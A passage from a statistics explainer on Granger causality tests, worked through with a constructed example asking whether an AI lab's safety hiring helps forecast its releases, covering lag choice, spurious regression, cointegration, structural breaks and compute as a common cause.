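F = [(1.00 − 0.60) / 2] / [0.60 / 8] = 0.200 / 0.075 ≈ 2.67.

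The p-value is the probability of an F at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. When q is 2, the analyst can work it out by hand:

p = (RSS full / RSS restricted)^((T − k)/2) = 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13.

Adding safety hiring to the regression cut the squared error by 40 percent, but the analyst still can't reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5 percent level.

A cut of that size is only modest evidence, because adding any series to a least-squares regression tends to reduce the squared error. Two lags of pure noise would reduce it by about 20 percent on average here, since they use up two of the restricted model's ten degrees of freedom. The safety lags would have to reduce it by 53 percent to reach p = 0.05.

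The same 40 percent cut would be convincing with twice as many quarters. Thirty-two quarters give 29 rows and 24 degrees of freedom, so the p-value would be 0.6¹², or about 0.002, and a 22 percent cut would be enough to reach 0.05. A small p-value can therefore come from a strong relation or from a long record. For this reason, *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026), which uses the Granger test as one of several ways to rank possible causes, treats the result as evidence that an effect over time is nonzero, not as a measure of its size. The p-value of 0.13 also doesn't show that safety hiring is irrelevant to releases, because sixteen quarters are too few to tell a useful predictor from a useless one unless the relation is very strong.

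### Choosing the number of lags

The result depends on how many lags the models include. The full model can miss a relation that appears only after a long delay if it has too few lags, while too many use up degrees of freedom on unnecessary coefficients and make false positives more likely.

Many analysts choose the number with an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra coefficients. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a single equation, leaving out a constant that is the same for every model,

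AIC = T ln(RSS) + 2k
BIC = T ln(RSS) + k ln(T).

The analyst computes the score for each candidate number of lags and chooses the number with the lowest score. The analyst must fit every candidate model to the same rows, so if the longest model has three lags, the 16 quarters supply 12 rows for every model. The made-up figures below show how the two criteria can disagree.

| Lags of each series | Coefficients | Degrees of freedom | RSS of full model | AIC | BIC |
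|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.80 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.55 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.48 | 5.2 | 8.6 |

AIC is lowest with two lags and BIC with one, because BIC penalizes each coefficient by ln(12) ≈ 2.5 and AIC by only 2. The two criteria usually disagree in this direction. *Meta-Granger Causality Testing* (Bruns and Stern, 2015) reports that AIC tends to select too many lags and BIC too few, and that both errors become more common as the degrees of freedom shrink. Adding more series doesn't help. In the simulations of *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* (2025), BIC often selected the wrong number of lags when the sample was small and the model included ten series.

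An information criterion is also no substitute for the F test. In the worked example, adding the two safety lags changes T ln(RSS) by 13 ln(0.6) ≈ −6.6. The penalty for two coefficients is 4 under AIC and 5.1 under BIC, so both criteria would keep the safety lags even though they were not significant in the F test. A small-sample correction to AIC, which Bruns and Stern trace to Hurvich and Tsai (1989), raises the penalty to 13, so the corrected AIC would drop them. Bruns and Stern say few analysts use such corrections.

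A long delay causes a different problem. In *Lag Order Selection for Granger Causality Estimation*, Sylvester, Thornton and colleagues simulated series of 1,000 points in which one series followed another with a delay of 7 to 21 periods. Even at the lowest noise level, BIC missed the true delay by about 11 periods on average, usually by choosing too few lags. AIC missed by only 0.4 periods at the lowest noise level but by almost 10 at the highest. A model that reaches lag 7 must also include lags 1 to 6, which add to the penalty for model size even if they contribute nothing. Monthly data on an AI lab could easily have this pattern if safety hiring shows up in releases only after half a year.

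Sylvester and colleagues propose choosing the lag with the smallest p-value instead. This came closer to the true delay in noisy data, but they describe it as a heuristic that does not predictably control false positives, and they tested it on series far longer than any lab's record.

With a record as short as 16 quarters, it is better to choose the number of lags before running the test, based on how long safety work takes to affect a release. If new evaluators need a quarter to start work and up to another quarter to test a model, two quarterly lags are enough. The right number depends on the measure. For example, a test on job advertisements needs a longer lag than a test on headcount.

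The analyst can then repeat the test with one more lag and one fewer to check the chosen result, not to pick a different one. *grangersearch*, a software package for running many Granger tests (Korfiatis, 2026), includes an example with 84 quarters of Canadian data. Past employment helped to forecast unemployment at every lag length from one to eight, so the finding did not depend on which of these lengths was used.

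### Checking the errors

Before relying on F, the analyst should check that the full model's residuals, which are its estimated errors, show no pattern over time. If a positive error tends to follow another positive error, the model has left out something predictable, and the p-value may be wrong. For example, if a lab releases one major AI model a year, always in March, a regression with one or two quarterly lags can't reproduce this schedule, and its residuals will be correlated four quarters apart.

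With 13 rows, the check for correlation between successive residuals is weak. The correlation has to exceed roughly 2/√13 ≈ 0.55 to stand out from chance, so a correlation of 0.4, which is large enough to distort the test, could go unnoticed. Plotting the residuals is still worthwhile because it will show whether one unusual quarter produced the result. If F falls from 5 to 1 when the analyst leaves out the quarter of a single major release, the result depends on that release and isn't evidence of a regular relation.

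The F distribution is only approximate when a model includes lags of the series it predicts. In simulations with 30 observations, Ashley and Tsang (2014), in *Credible Granger-Causality Inference with Modest Sample Lengths*, found that a nominal 5 percent F test rejected a true null hypothesis 7.2 percent of the time. For other tests, they got rates close to 5 percent with a bootstrap. In a bootstrap, a computer generates thousands of artificial records by reshuffling the residuals, then counts how often chance produces a statistic as large as the real one.

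Release counts require more caution than scores. Shojaie and Fox point out that the standard test assumes a continuous series. A lab's quarterly release counts are more likely to be 0, 1 or 2. A linear model fitted to these counts can forecast minus 0.3 releases, and its errors can't follow the normal distribution that the exact F test requires.

### The reverse test

The analyst should also swap the two series and test whether past releases help to forecast safety effort:

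s(t) = c₀ + c₁s(t−1) + c₂s(t−2) + d₁r(t−1) + d₂r(t−2) + v(t).

The null hypothesis is now d₁ = d₂ = 0, and the restricted model contains only the lags of s. This test is relevant to the response explanation, in which a lab hires safety staff because of its earlier models.

The Canadian results were clear in both directions. With two lags, Korfiatis reports a p-value of 0.000003 for employment as a predictor of unemployment and 0.30 for the reverse. The two p-values for an AI lab will rarely be so far apart. In the constructed example, suppose past releases cut the squared error in forecasting safety hiring by 55 percent. The p-value is then 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.04, compared with 0.13 for safety hiring as a predictor of releases.

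The two improvements, 55 and 40 percent, are close, and their p-values fall on different sides of 0.05 partly by luck, so the tests don't show that influence runs only from releases to safety hiring. If both tests had been significant, that would have indicated either feedback in Granger's sense or a common cause that reaches each series with a mixture of delays.

### Sign and size

The F statistic is computed from squared errors, so it doesn't show whether the relation is positive or negative. To find the sign, the analyst has to look at the coefficients and their standard errors.

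Suppose the full model gives a₁ = 0.2, a₂ = 0.1, b₁ = −0.30 and b₂ = 0.25. If the lab adds ten safety staff in one quarter and nothing else changes, the forecast gain for the next quarter falls by 0.30 points. The forecast for the quarter after that rises by 0.25 points directly, less 0.06 points because a low gain tends to precede another low gain, for a net rise of 0.19. The total over all later quarters is

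(b₁ + b₂) / (1 − a₁ − a₂) = −0.05 / 0.7 ≈ −0.07 points.

Both coefficients are sizable but their sum is close to zero, which is the pattern of a postponed release. An analyst who reported only the sum would miss the delay.

If the standard error of b₁ is 0.16, the 95 percent confidence interval with 8 degrees of freedom runs from −0.67 to 0.07. The data are then compatible with a large delay, no delay or a slight speedup, so reporting the interval is much more informative than reporting only that the result is "not significant".

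### Forecasts of unseen data

The steps so far evaluate both models on the same quarters used to estimate them, but Granger's definition concerns forecasts of outcomes that aren't yet known. A model can fit old data well because it matches random variation in them, especially if the analyst tried several versions and kept the best.

A stricter check is to fit both models to the earlier part of the record and compare their forecasts of the remaining quarters. *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee, 1980) applied this check to a question similar to the one about safety and releases. Advertising and consumer spending rise and fall together. Advertising may make people spend more, or companies may set their advertising budgets according to sales.

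They used quarterly US data from 1956 to 1975, 80 observations in all, on national advertising and on consumer spending on goods, both per person and in logarithms. They built their models on the first 60 quarters and kept the last 20 for the final comparison. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Model each series from its own past and keep the residuals, the part its past doesn't predict.
2. Correlate the two sets of residuals at various leads and lags, to see which series might help to forecast the other.
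3. Build models that relate the residuals of one series to those of the other.
4. Use these to build models of the original series.
5. Forecast each of the last 20 quarters one step ahead, and compare the squared errors with those of the models that use only one series.

The residuals had a correlation of 0.50 within the same quarter, which gives no information about direction. An early model that used past advertising to predict consumption fitted the first 60 quarters well, with an error variance 13 percent lower than that of a model using only past consumption. On the last 20 quarters, which were not used for fitting, its mean squared error was 11 percent higher. A model that used past consumption to predict advertising improved the fit by only 4 percent but reduced the error on the last 20 quarters by 17 percent, so choosing between the two models by fit would have favored the one that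 forecast worse.

In the final models, past advertising lowered the error in forecasting consumption by 5.1 percent, which was not significant. Past consumption lowered the error in forecasting advertising by 26 percent, significant at just under the 9.2 percent level. Ashley and colleagues concluded that consumption appeared to cause advertising in Granger's sense, but called the evidence "hardly overwhelming." They had kept only 20 quarters for the comparison and said they would divide the data more evenly if they did the study again.

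The study's coefficient on past advertising was negative, which the three economists at first thought made no economic sense. Christopher Sims, another economist, pointed out that advertising might lead people to buy durable goods sooner and so buy less later. A safety measure that changes the timing of an AI lab's release would produce the same kind of puzzling sign.

The advertising figures were also probably less accurate than the consumption figures. Ashley and colleagues acknowledged that this alone can make the well-measured series seem to cause the badly measured one, though they doubted the errors were large enough to matter. An AI lab's release dates are exact, but figures for its safety effort are rough estimates. Measurement error could therefore make releases seem to drive safety effort, the same result one would expect if labs hire safety staff in response to their models.

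Holding out data from a short series makes a real relation harder to detect. Ashley and Tsang report that establishing a 20 percent reduction in squared error typically takes 80 to 100 held-out observations. In quarterly data, that is at least 20 years, longer than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has existed. In their simulations with 30 observations, the ordinary F test detected a real relation 77 percent of the time, while a comparison on five held-out periods detected it 26 percent of the time.

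One proposed compromise is cross-sample validation. The analyst fits the models to the first part of the record and predicts the second, then does the reverse, repeats this for every possible dividing point, and combines the results. The recommended version detected the relation 43 percent of the time with 30 observations. But each part must contain more rows than the model has coefficients. With 13 rows and five coefficients, only two dividing points are possible, so the method would add little to the worked example.

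Some econometricians doubt that tests on held-out data deserve more trust than tests on the full sample. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that a researcher who has seen how a model performs on the held-out period can keep trying other models until one does well there too. They find that if the critical values account for this search, full-sample tests are equally reliable and often more likely to detect a real relation. On this view, a model that fits well may forecast badly because there are few held-out observations, rather than because the finding is false.

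Their objection applies to data that already exist. An analyst can avoid it by publishing the two models now, with their coefficients fixed, and scoring them on future releases, whose outcomes nobody can search through in advance. This is slow, because a year of quarterly releases would supply only four forecasts to compare. For an AI lab, the most sensible course is probably to run the F test on the full record with lags fixed beforehand, and to treat any positive result as provisional until it has survived a few years of published forecasts.

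### Useful forecasts without a causal effect

Some decisions require only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a policymaker who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella, which is worth taking if rain is likely, whatever the cause. The paper contrasts this with a policymaker facing a drought who considers paying for a rain dance, which is worthwhile only if it causes rain.

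The first policymaker is like a regulator who wants to change when models come out by requiring more safety staff, and the second is like an outside testing institute that needs to know when the next model will arrive. Suppose the institute loses 1 unit by keeping a team free for a quarter and 3 units by having no team when a model arrives. Keeping the team free is worthwhile if the chance of a release is above one in three. If the lab releases a major model in 25 percent of all quarters but in 50 percent of the quarters that follow a jump in safety hiring, the institute should free a team whenever it sees a jump. This holds whether the new staff made the release possible or the lab hired them because it had already planned a release.

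In *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025) use Granger causality to test whether discussion of language models helps predict changes in the labor market. They compared the amount of discussion on Reddit and in the news with job postings, hiring and unemployment in 13 groups of occupations, mainly between June 2022 and June 2024. Discussion preceded changes in employment by one to seven months. This lead can be useful even if the discussion doesn't cause the changes, since people may simply write about a new tool before its effects reach the employment figures.

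A series also has to be available in time to serve as a warning. Anthropic's figure for the safety share of its compute in mid-July 2026 came out in mid-September, too late to warn of an August release. Job postings are public the same day, so they work better as a warning, despite their flaws as a measure of safety effort.

This kind of warning can stop working without notice. If the lab starts using outside contractors for its evaluations, or delays its job ads because it knows rivals read them, safety hiring will no longer precede releases in the same way. The institute should therefore keep comparing its forecasts with those of the restricted model, which uses only the lab's release history, and drop the hiring data if they no longer make the forecasts better.

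## Removing shared trends before testing

The worked example used changes in safety staff and capability scores because the levels of both series tend to rise. Two series that rise together can look closely related even if neither contains information about the other.

Suppose a lab's score on a capability index rises by exactly 2 points a quarter, while its safety staff grows by exactly 10.5 percent a quarter, from 40 people to about 60 in a year. Let R(t) be the points gained by quarter t, and let S(t) be the natural logarithm of the staff divided by its starting size. Then

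R(t) = 2t
S(t) = 0.1t.

An analyst can forecast the score from last quarter's score or from last quarter's staff:

R(t) = R(t−1) + 2
R(t) = 20S(t−1) + 2.

Both equations predict every quarter without error, and so does any weighted average of them. A regression that contains both predictors therefore has no unique coefficients, and the F statistic is zero divided by zero because neither of the models it compares leaves any error. Granger gave an example of this kind in 1969 and saw "no way of deciding" whether one series was a cause of the other. He considered favoring the simpler forecasting rule, but the two equations here are equally simple.

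Differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous period, turns the trends in the two series into constants, 2 and 0.1, which can't improve a forecast. Any evidence about safety and releases must therefore come from departures from the trend, such as a quarter of unusually fast hiring followed by one in which the score stalls. The trend no longer creates a relation by itself, though a surge in compute could still cause both departures.

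### Fixed trends and unit roots

The right way to remove a trend depends on what happens after a shock. Two models of the capability score both rise by 2 points a quarter on average:

Fixed trend: R(t) = 2t + e(t)
Unit root: R(t) = R(t−1) + 2 + e(t)

Here e(t) is a random shock, independent from quarter to quarter. A series with a unit root wanders without returning to a fixed level or trend line. The simplest case is a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. After 16 quarters, its typical distance from the starting point is four times a typical step. Suppose a lucky discovery adds 3 points to the score in the fifth quarter. If the score follows a fixed trend, it is expected to be back on its old line in the sixth. If it has a unit root, every later score is 3 points higher than it would have been without the discovery.

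An AI lab's data could follow either a fixed trend or a unit root. If the lab uses a discovery in every later model, the gain in its score is permanent, as with a unit root. If it would have made the same discovery two quarters later anyway, the score returns to its earlier trend. Safety headcount will tend to follow a fixed trend if the lab hires toward a planned number, but not if it plans each quarter's hiring based on its current headcount.

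*Testing for Granger Causality* (Giles, 2011) recommends checking each series with two tests that have opposite null hypotheses. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test starts from the assumption that the series has a unit root, meaning that shocks shift it permanently, while the KPSS test starts from the assumption that it is stationary. With 16 quarters of data, the two tests will often fail to give a clear answer, because a slow return to trend is hard to distinguish from a permanent shift in such a short record. If a departure from trend shrinks by 10 percent a quarter, for example, 43 percent of it remains after two years.

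### Spurious regression

A spurious regression shows a significant relation between unrelated series because both wander or trend. The statistician Udny Yule described such "nonsense correlations" in 1926. One of his examples was a correlation of about 0.95 between the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often regressions show a relation between unrelated series. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 periods long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. At the 5 percent level, about 5 of the pairs should have appeared related by chance, but roughly three-quarters did. The t statistic, a coefficient divided by its standard error, averaged 4.5 in absolute value instead of the expected 0.8. They calculated that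 such a coefficient would need a t statistic of 11.2, rather than the usual 2 or so, to be significant.

In a second set of simulations, Granger and Newbold found that the false-positive rate rose from 76 percent with one unrelated random walk as a predictor to 96 percent with five. When they used the changes in the same series, the rate stayed between 2 and 10 percent.

Testing the levels gives misleading results because a random walk changes little from one period to the next. Each value is close to the one before, so 50 values contain much less information than 50 independent observations, and the usual test doesn't account for this.

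Granger and Newbold also give a real example with 16 yearly observations, the same number as the quarterly observations in the worked example. Sheppard (1971) regressed British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and on spending that does not depend on income. The adjusted R², which measures the share of variation explained after a correction for the number of predictors, was 99 percent in levels but −3 percent in year-to-year changes. A negative value means that the predictors explained no more of the variation than unrelated variables would be expected to.

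A more flexible measure of association doesn't solve the problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies distance correlation, which can detect nonlinear relations. It cites simulations in which 1,000 pairs of independent random walks, each 500 steps long, produced substantial distance correlations.

A Granger test is less exposed to this problem than these regressions because both of its models already include past releases, which account for much of the wandering. Granger and Newbold expected lags of the predicted series to reduce the problem but doubted that they would eliminate it.

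### Cointegration

Two wandering series sometimes have a real long-run relationship. They are cointegrated if each has a unit root but some combination of them is stationary. Watson (1994), in *Vector Autoregressions and Cointegration*, gives the example of consumption and output. In a standard model of economic growth, both keep rising in response to permanent shocks, but the ratio between them is stable.

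An AI lab might try to keep its safety staff in proportion to the capability of its models. In the example above, the gap

G(t) = S(t) − 0.05R(t)

is always zero. That alone doesn't make the series cointegrated, because some combination of any two straight lines is flat. Cointegration requires the random wandering to cancel as well.

Suppose it does, and a new model puts the score 4 points above its trend. The gap falls to −0.2, so the lab has about 18 percent fewer safety staff than usual for that level of capability. If extra hiring closes 25 percent of the gap each quarter, safety staff will grow by about 16 percent in the next quarter instead of 10.5 percent. Past releases then help to forecast safety hiring, as the response explanation implies. The lab could instead hold back its next model until the safety team catches up, in which case past safety staff would help to forecast releases.

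When two series are cointegrated, at least one of them has to adjust, or the gap between them would never close. Cointegration therefore implies Granger causality in at least one direction, as Giles points out, although Granger causality can exist without cointegration. Giles uses this to check the final result. If the series appear to be cointegrated but the Granger test finds no causality in either direction, the results conflict, possibly because the sample is too small.

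### Differencing, detrending and their costs

For most lab data, the simplest remedy is to take logarithms of anything that grows by a percentage, such as headcount or compute spending, and then difference each series. Without logarithms, a team that grows by 10 percent a quarter adds 4 people when it has 40 and 10 when it has 100, so its changes still trend upward. The change in the logarithm stays at about 0.095. A capability index that already rises by a similar number of points each quarter can be differenced without taking logarithms.

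Differencing loses one observation and magnifies measurement error. If each headcount estimate has an independent error of about 3 people, the error in the change is about 3√2 ≈ 4.2 people, larger than the 4 people that a growing team of 40 adds. Errors in consecutive changes are also linked, because an overestimate in March makes the first quarter's hiring look too high and the second quarter's too low. In Granger and Newbold's simulations of random walks with added noise, a 5 percent test on the changes gave false positives about 10 percent of the time.

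Differencing does more harm if the series are cointegrated, because it discards the gap between them. In the staffing example, a test on changes alone could account for a recent jump in the score, but not for whether the safety team was already too small for the lab's models. Estima, which makes statistical software, notes that a VAR in differences is misspecified when the series are cointegrated.

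Granger and Newbold recommended differencing strongly autocorrelated series (those whose successive values are closely related), but didn't consider it a universal solution. They suggested building models in both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. If safety staffing predicts the capability score in levels but not in changes, a shared trend is the most likely reason, though cointegration is also possible.

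Detrending works better than differencing when the trend is fixed. The analyst adds the date, t, as a predictor in both the restricted and the full model, so that the other coefficients describe departures from a straight line. Differencing such a series would create an artificial pattern, because the change in 2t + e(t) is 2 + e(t) − e(t−1), so a high value tends to be followed by a low one. But if the series has a unit root, subtracting a line doesn't remove its random wandering, and the test may still give a spurious result.

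### The Toda and Yamamoto procedure

Running the ordinary test on levels doesn't remove the need to know which kind of trend the series have. Toda and Phillips (1993), in *Vector Autoregressions and Causality*, worked out how such tests behave in large samples and called their results "not encouraging." The correct cutoff for the test statistic depends on how many unit roots the series have and how they are cointegrated. Even when both are known, the cutoff may depend on other quantities that can't be learned from the data.

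Toda and Yamamoto (1995), in *Statistical inference in vector autoregressions with possibly integrated processes*, proposed a way around the difficulty. It relies on the order of integration, the number of times an analyst must difference a series to make it stationary. A random walk has order 1. The steps are:

1. Decide the highest order of integration that any of the series might have, and call it d.
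2. Choose the number of lags, k, for a model in levels.
3. Estimate the model with k + d lags of every series.
4. Test only the first k lags of the series under test, and ignore the extra ones.

The extra lag works by absorbing the wandering. With k = 2 and d = 1, the safety terms in the release equation are b₁S(t−1) + b₂S(t−2) + b₃S(t−3). Bauer and Maynard show that one can rewrite such terms as

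b₁[S(t−1) − S(t−3)] + b₂[S(t−2) − S(t−3)] + (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)S(t−3).

The two tested coefficients, b₁ and b₂, now multiply changes in safety staff, which are stationary. Only the last term contains the nonstationary level, and its coefficient is not tested. In large samples, the test statistic therefore follows its usual distribution whether or not the series have unit roots or are cointegrated.

Giles illustrates the procedure with monthly prices of Arabica and Robusta coffee. Information criteria suggested three lags, but the residuals remained autocorrelated until the model had six. Giles added a seventh and tested the first six. Past Arabica prices helped forecast Robusta prices at the 10 percent level, and there was no significant evidence of the reverse. With seven lags of two series, each equation has 15 coefficients. For an AI lab, 16 quarters of data would leave only 9 usable rows,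 too few to estimate them.

Even the smallest version of the procedure uses up many of the degrees of freedom in a short record. The table compares the methods for 16 quarters and two tested lags. The last column shows how much the safety lags must reduce the squared error to reach p = 0.05, calculated from the F distribution as in the worked example.

| Method | Usable rows | Coefficients | Degrees of freedom | Reduction needed |
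|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differencing | 13 | 5 | 8 | 53% |
| Levels with a time trend | 14 | 6 | 8 | 53% |
| Toda and Yamamoto, one extra lag | 13 | 7 | 6 | 63% |
| Toda and Yamamoto, two extra lags | 12 | 9 | 3 | 86% |

The usual cutoff for the Toda and Yamamoto test comes from large-sample theory and is too lenient here. With one extra lag, a 50 percent reduction would count as significant at the 5 percent level, but under the F distribution a reduction that large has a 12.5 percent probability of arising by chance.

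Econometricians disagree about the procedure even for long records. Estima's *Toda-Yamamoto Causality Test* argues that the procedure isn't a true test of Granger causality, because the untested lag can stand in for the tested ones. In a simulation with 500 observations, one series closed 2.5 percent of its gap with another in each period. The procedure detected this influence about 10 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the ordinary test in levels.

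Clarke and Mirza view the extra-lag method more favorably in *Some Finite Sample Results on Testing for Granger Noncausality*. They used simulations to compare it with the common practice of testing for cointegration first and then choosing a model to match. The common practice could produce far too many false positives, while the extra-lag method controlled them better, often with little loss of power.

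These findings are compatible, since Estima chose a case in which all of the influence runs through a slowly closing gap. But that case could easily arise at an AI lab that gradually adjusts its safety staff to the capability of its models. With 16 quarters of data, it is probably best to use the test on differenced data as the main test and the Toda and Yamamoto version as a check, and to specify both in advance. A positive result in both would be hard to attribute to a shared trend, but a negative result in both would be only weak evidence against an influence, because each method can miss a slow adjustment.

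### When the pace of progress changes

All of these methods assume that one set of coefficients describes the whole record. Recent evidence casts doubt on that assumption. In its November 2026 assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analyzed, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

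Econometricians call a lasting change of this kind a structural break, and a single one can produce a false Granger result. Suppose a lab's score rises by 2 points a quarter for eight quarters and by 4 points a quarter for the next seven. One quarter before the score speeds up, the quarterly growth in log safety staff rises from 0.05 to 0.15 for unrelated reasons. Writing r and s for the changes in R and S, the equation

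r(t) = 1 + 20s(t−1)

then fits every quarter perfectly, while a forecast based on past scores misses the jump. The Granger test would find overwhelming evidence for safety hiring as a predictor, all of it from one coincidence. Differencing doesn't help, because the break is in the changes themselves.

The break would show up clearly in a plot of the errors. An analyst who assumed a constant rate would estimate it at about 2.9 points a quarter, and the errors would be negative for eight quarters and then positive for seven. Their running total would fall steadily until the break and then climb back to zero.

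Fitting separate models before and after the break would be the most thorough check, but estimating two sets of five coefficients from 13 rows would leave only 3 degrees of freedom. A dummy variable, which Giles recommends for short samples, requires fewer coefficients. It is added to the equation for the series that breaks and equals 0 before the break and 1 afterward. In the example, the dummy accounts for the whole jump, and safety hiring no longer improves the forecast.

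The date of the break should come from outside the data being tested, because an analyst who tries every quarter will usually find one that seems to fit. *Coupled-NeuralHP*, for example, found its strongest apparent break in a placebo month. For Anthropic, METR's date of October 2025 is a reasonable choice.

The form of the break is less certain. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a one-time jump with the Mythos model followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In differenced data, a one-time jump is a single very large gain, so it needs a dummy for that quarter only. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a jump with no later acceleration, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. A release series contains only the public models, so an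 analyst using it might choose the wrong form.

Trend breaks also differ between labs. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that the rate of progress roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, each lab may have sped up when it began large-scale training of models to reason, which Anthropic did later. An analyst who combined the two labs and used a single break date would misdate the break for at least one of them.

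The Toda and Yamamoto procedure offers little protection against breaks in the series. Bauer and Maynard show that a test with an extra lag can tolerate certain breaks in the predictor, here safety staff, but they don't allow for breaks in the average level of the series being predicted. A break can also distort the tests run before the procedure. Giles warns that in a short sample with a break, the Dickey–Fuller test tends to find unit roots that aren't there.

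A faster pace may also change how safety staff affect releases. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may have to speed up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress. If safety researchers gained even part of that speedup, they might finish testing a model in weeks instead of months. Suppose safety hiring delayed releases with a lag of two quarters in the early part of the record and one quarter in the later part, with a coefficient of −0.4 in both. A model fitted to the whole record could estimate about −0.2 at each lag, which is wrong for both periods. A dummy variable that shifts only the average wouldn't correct this.

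Adding a series for training compute probably wouldn't remove the break either. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the break began.

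## Controlling for compute growth

Compute can also cause departures from a shared trend, and these remain after the trend is removed. Suppose a new data center opens a few months early. The lab's safety researchers get more computing time in the next quarter, and the lab finishes a stronger model in the quarter after that. In a Granger test that leaves out compute, the safety work will show up as a predictor of the release.

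The usual remedy is to add past values of compute to both the restricted and the full model. Comparing the two models then shows whether safety effort improves a forecast that already uses past compute. This works only if the analyst measures compute accurately and includes the right lags.

### An example with a known common cause

In this constructed example, c(t) is the compute shock in quarter t, the amount by which the growth of a lab's compute differs from its average. The shock reaches safety effort after one quarter and releases after two:

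s(t) = c(t−1) + u(t)
r(t) = c(t−2) + v(t)

Here u and v stand for everything else that affects the two series. The variables c, u and v have variances of 1, 0.25 and 1, and they are independent of each other and from quarter to quarter. In this example, safety effort has no effect on releases.

Past releases do not help predict releases in quarter t, so the restricted model has an error variance of 2.0, half from compute and half from v. But the previous quarter's safety effort, s(t−1) = c(t−2) + u(t−1), contains the same compute shock that affects releases in quarter t. Its coefficient in the full model is its covariance with releases divided by its variance, 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the error variance falls to 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. Adding safety effort therefore reduces the error variance by 40 percent, even though safety effort has no effect on releases.

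If the analyst adds c(t−2) to both models, the false relation disappears. The only error left is v(t), which has a variance of 1.0. The coefficient on safety effort is zero because s(t−1) now adds only the irrelevant u(t−1).

Adding c(t−1) alone doesn't help. That shock hasn't affected releases yet and is unrelated to s(t−1), so the coefficient stays at 0.8 and the error variance at 1.2, even though the analyst has measured compute perfectly. This mistake is easy to make because BIC tends to select too few lags and could well settle on one lag of each series. The lags of compute should cover the longest likely delay between getting new chips and releasing a model trained on them, even if safety effort needs fewer lags. But each additional lag uses up a degree of freedom, and a short record has few.

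### When the compute data are noisy

Now suppose the analyst has only an estimate of compute, m(t) = c(t) + w(t), where the error w has variance 1. With the correct lag, m(t−2), the restricted model has an error variance of 1.5. Adding safety effort reduces this to 1.17, and the coefficient on safety effort is 0.67, not much below the 0.8 it had with no control for compute.

The coefficient stays high because safety effort and the compute estimate are both noisy readings of the same shock, and the regression gives more weight to the less noisy one, which in this lab is safety effort. Each reading's weight is proportional to one divided by its noise variance, which is 1/0.25 = 4 for safety effort and 1/1 = 1 for the compute estimate. The shocks themselves have a variance of 1 around their average, which adds another 1/1 = 1 to the total. The weight on safety effort is therefore 4/(4 + 1 +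 1) ≈ 0.67.

The table shows how accurate the control has to be.

| Compute series in both models | Error variance without safety effort | Error variance with safety effort | Coefficient on safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Exact, but only lag 1 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Lag 2, noise variance 1 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| Lag 2, noise variance 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
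| Lag 2, noise variance 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.16 |
| Lag 2, exact | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Real estimates of a lab's compute are not close to the bottom of the table. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from the electrical power of its data centers and, separately, from its spending on cloud services. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100 equivalents, but give 384,000 and 506,000 for a year earlier. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second. A test on differenced data uses growth rates, so a disagreement of this size could be as large as the shocks the analyst wants to control for.

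If a compute series is filled in at a constant growth rate, its log differences are the same in every quarter, so it provides no more protection than the first row of the table.

Combining several estimates helps a little. Shojaie and Fox describe factor-augmented VARs, in which economists condense many background series into a few common factors and add those to the model. An analyst could similarly combine a lab's spending, power use and chip counts. If two estimates have independent errors of variance 1, their average has an error variance of 0.5, and the false coefficient falls from 0.67 to 0.57. The coefficient would fall less if both estimates relied on the same leaked document or the same guess about chip prices.

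In *On the sensitivity of Granger Causality to errors-in-variables, linear transformations and subsampling* (2018), Anderson, Deistler and Dufour give a general theory of such errors. If the past of one group of series, A, doesn't improve forecasts of another group, B, then measurement error in A alone can't make A seem to Granger-cause B, but measurement error in B usually can, unless the two groups are independent.

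In the example, A is safety effort, and B is releases and compute together. The error in the compute estimate is therefore an error in B, which is why it produces a false finding. Errors in safety headcount are errors in A, so by themselves they can't make safety effort seem to predict releases. But they can distort the reverse test, which forecasts safety effort. At a lab where safety effort affects releases and nothing runs the other way, a badly measured headcount can make the influence appear to run in both directions.

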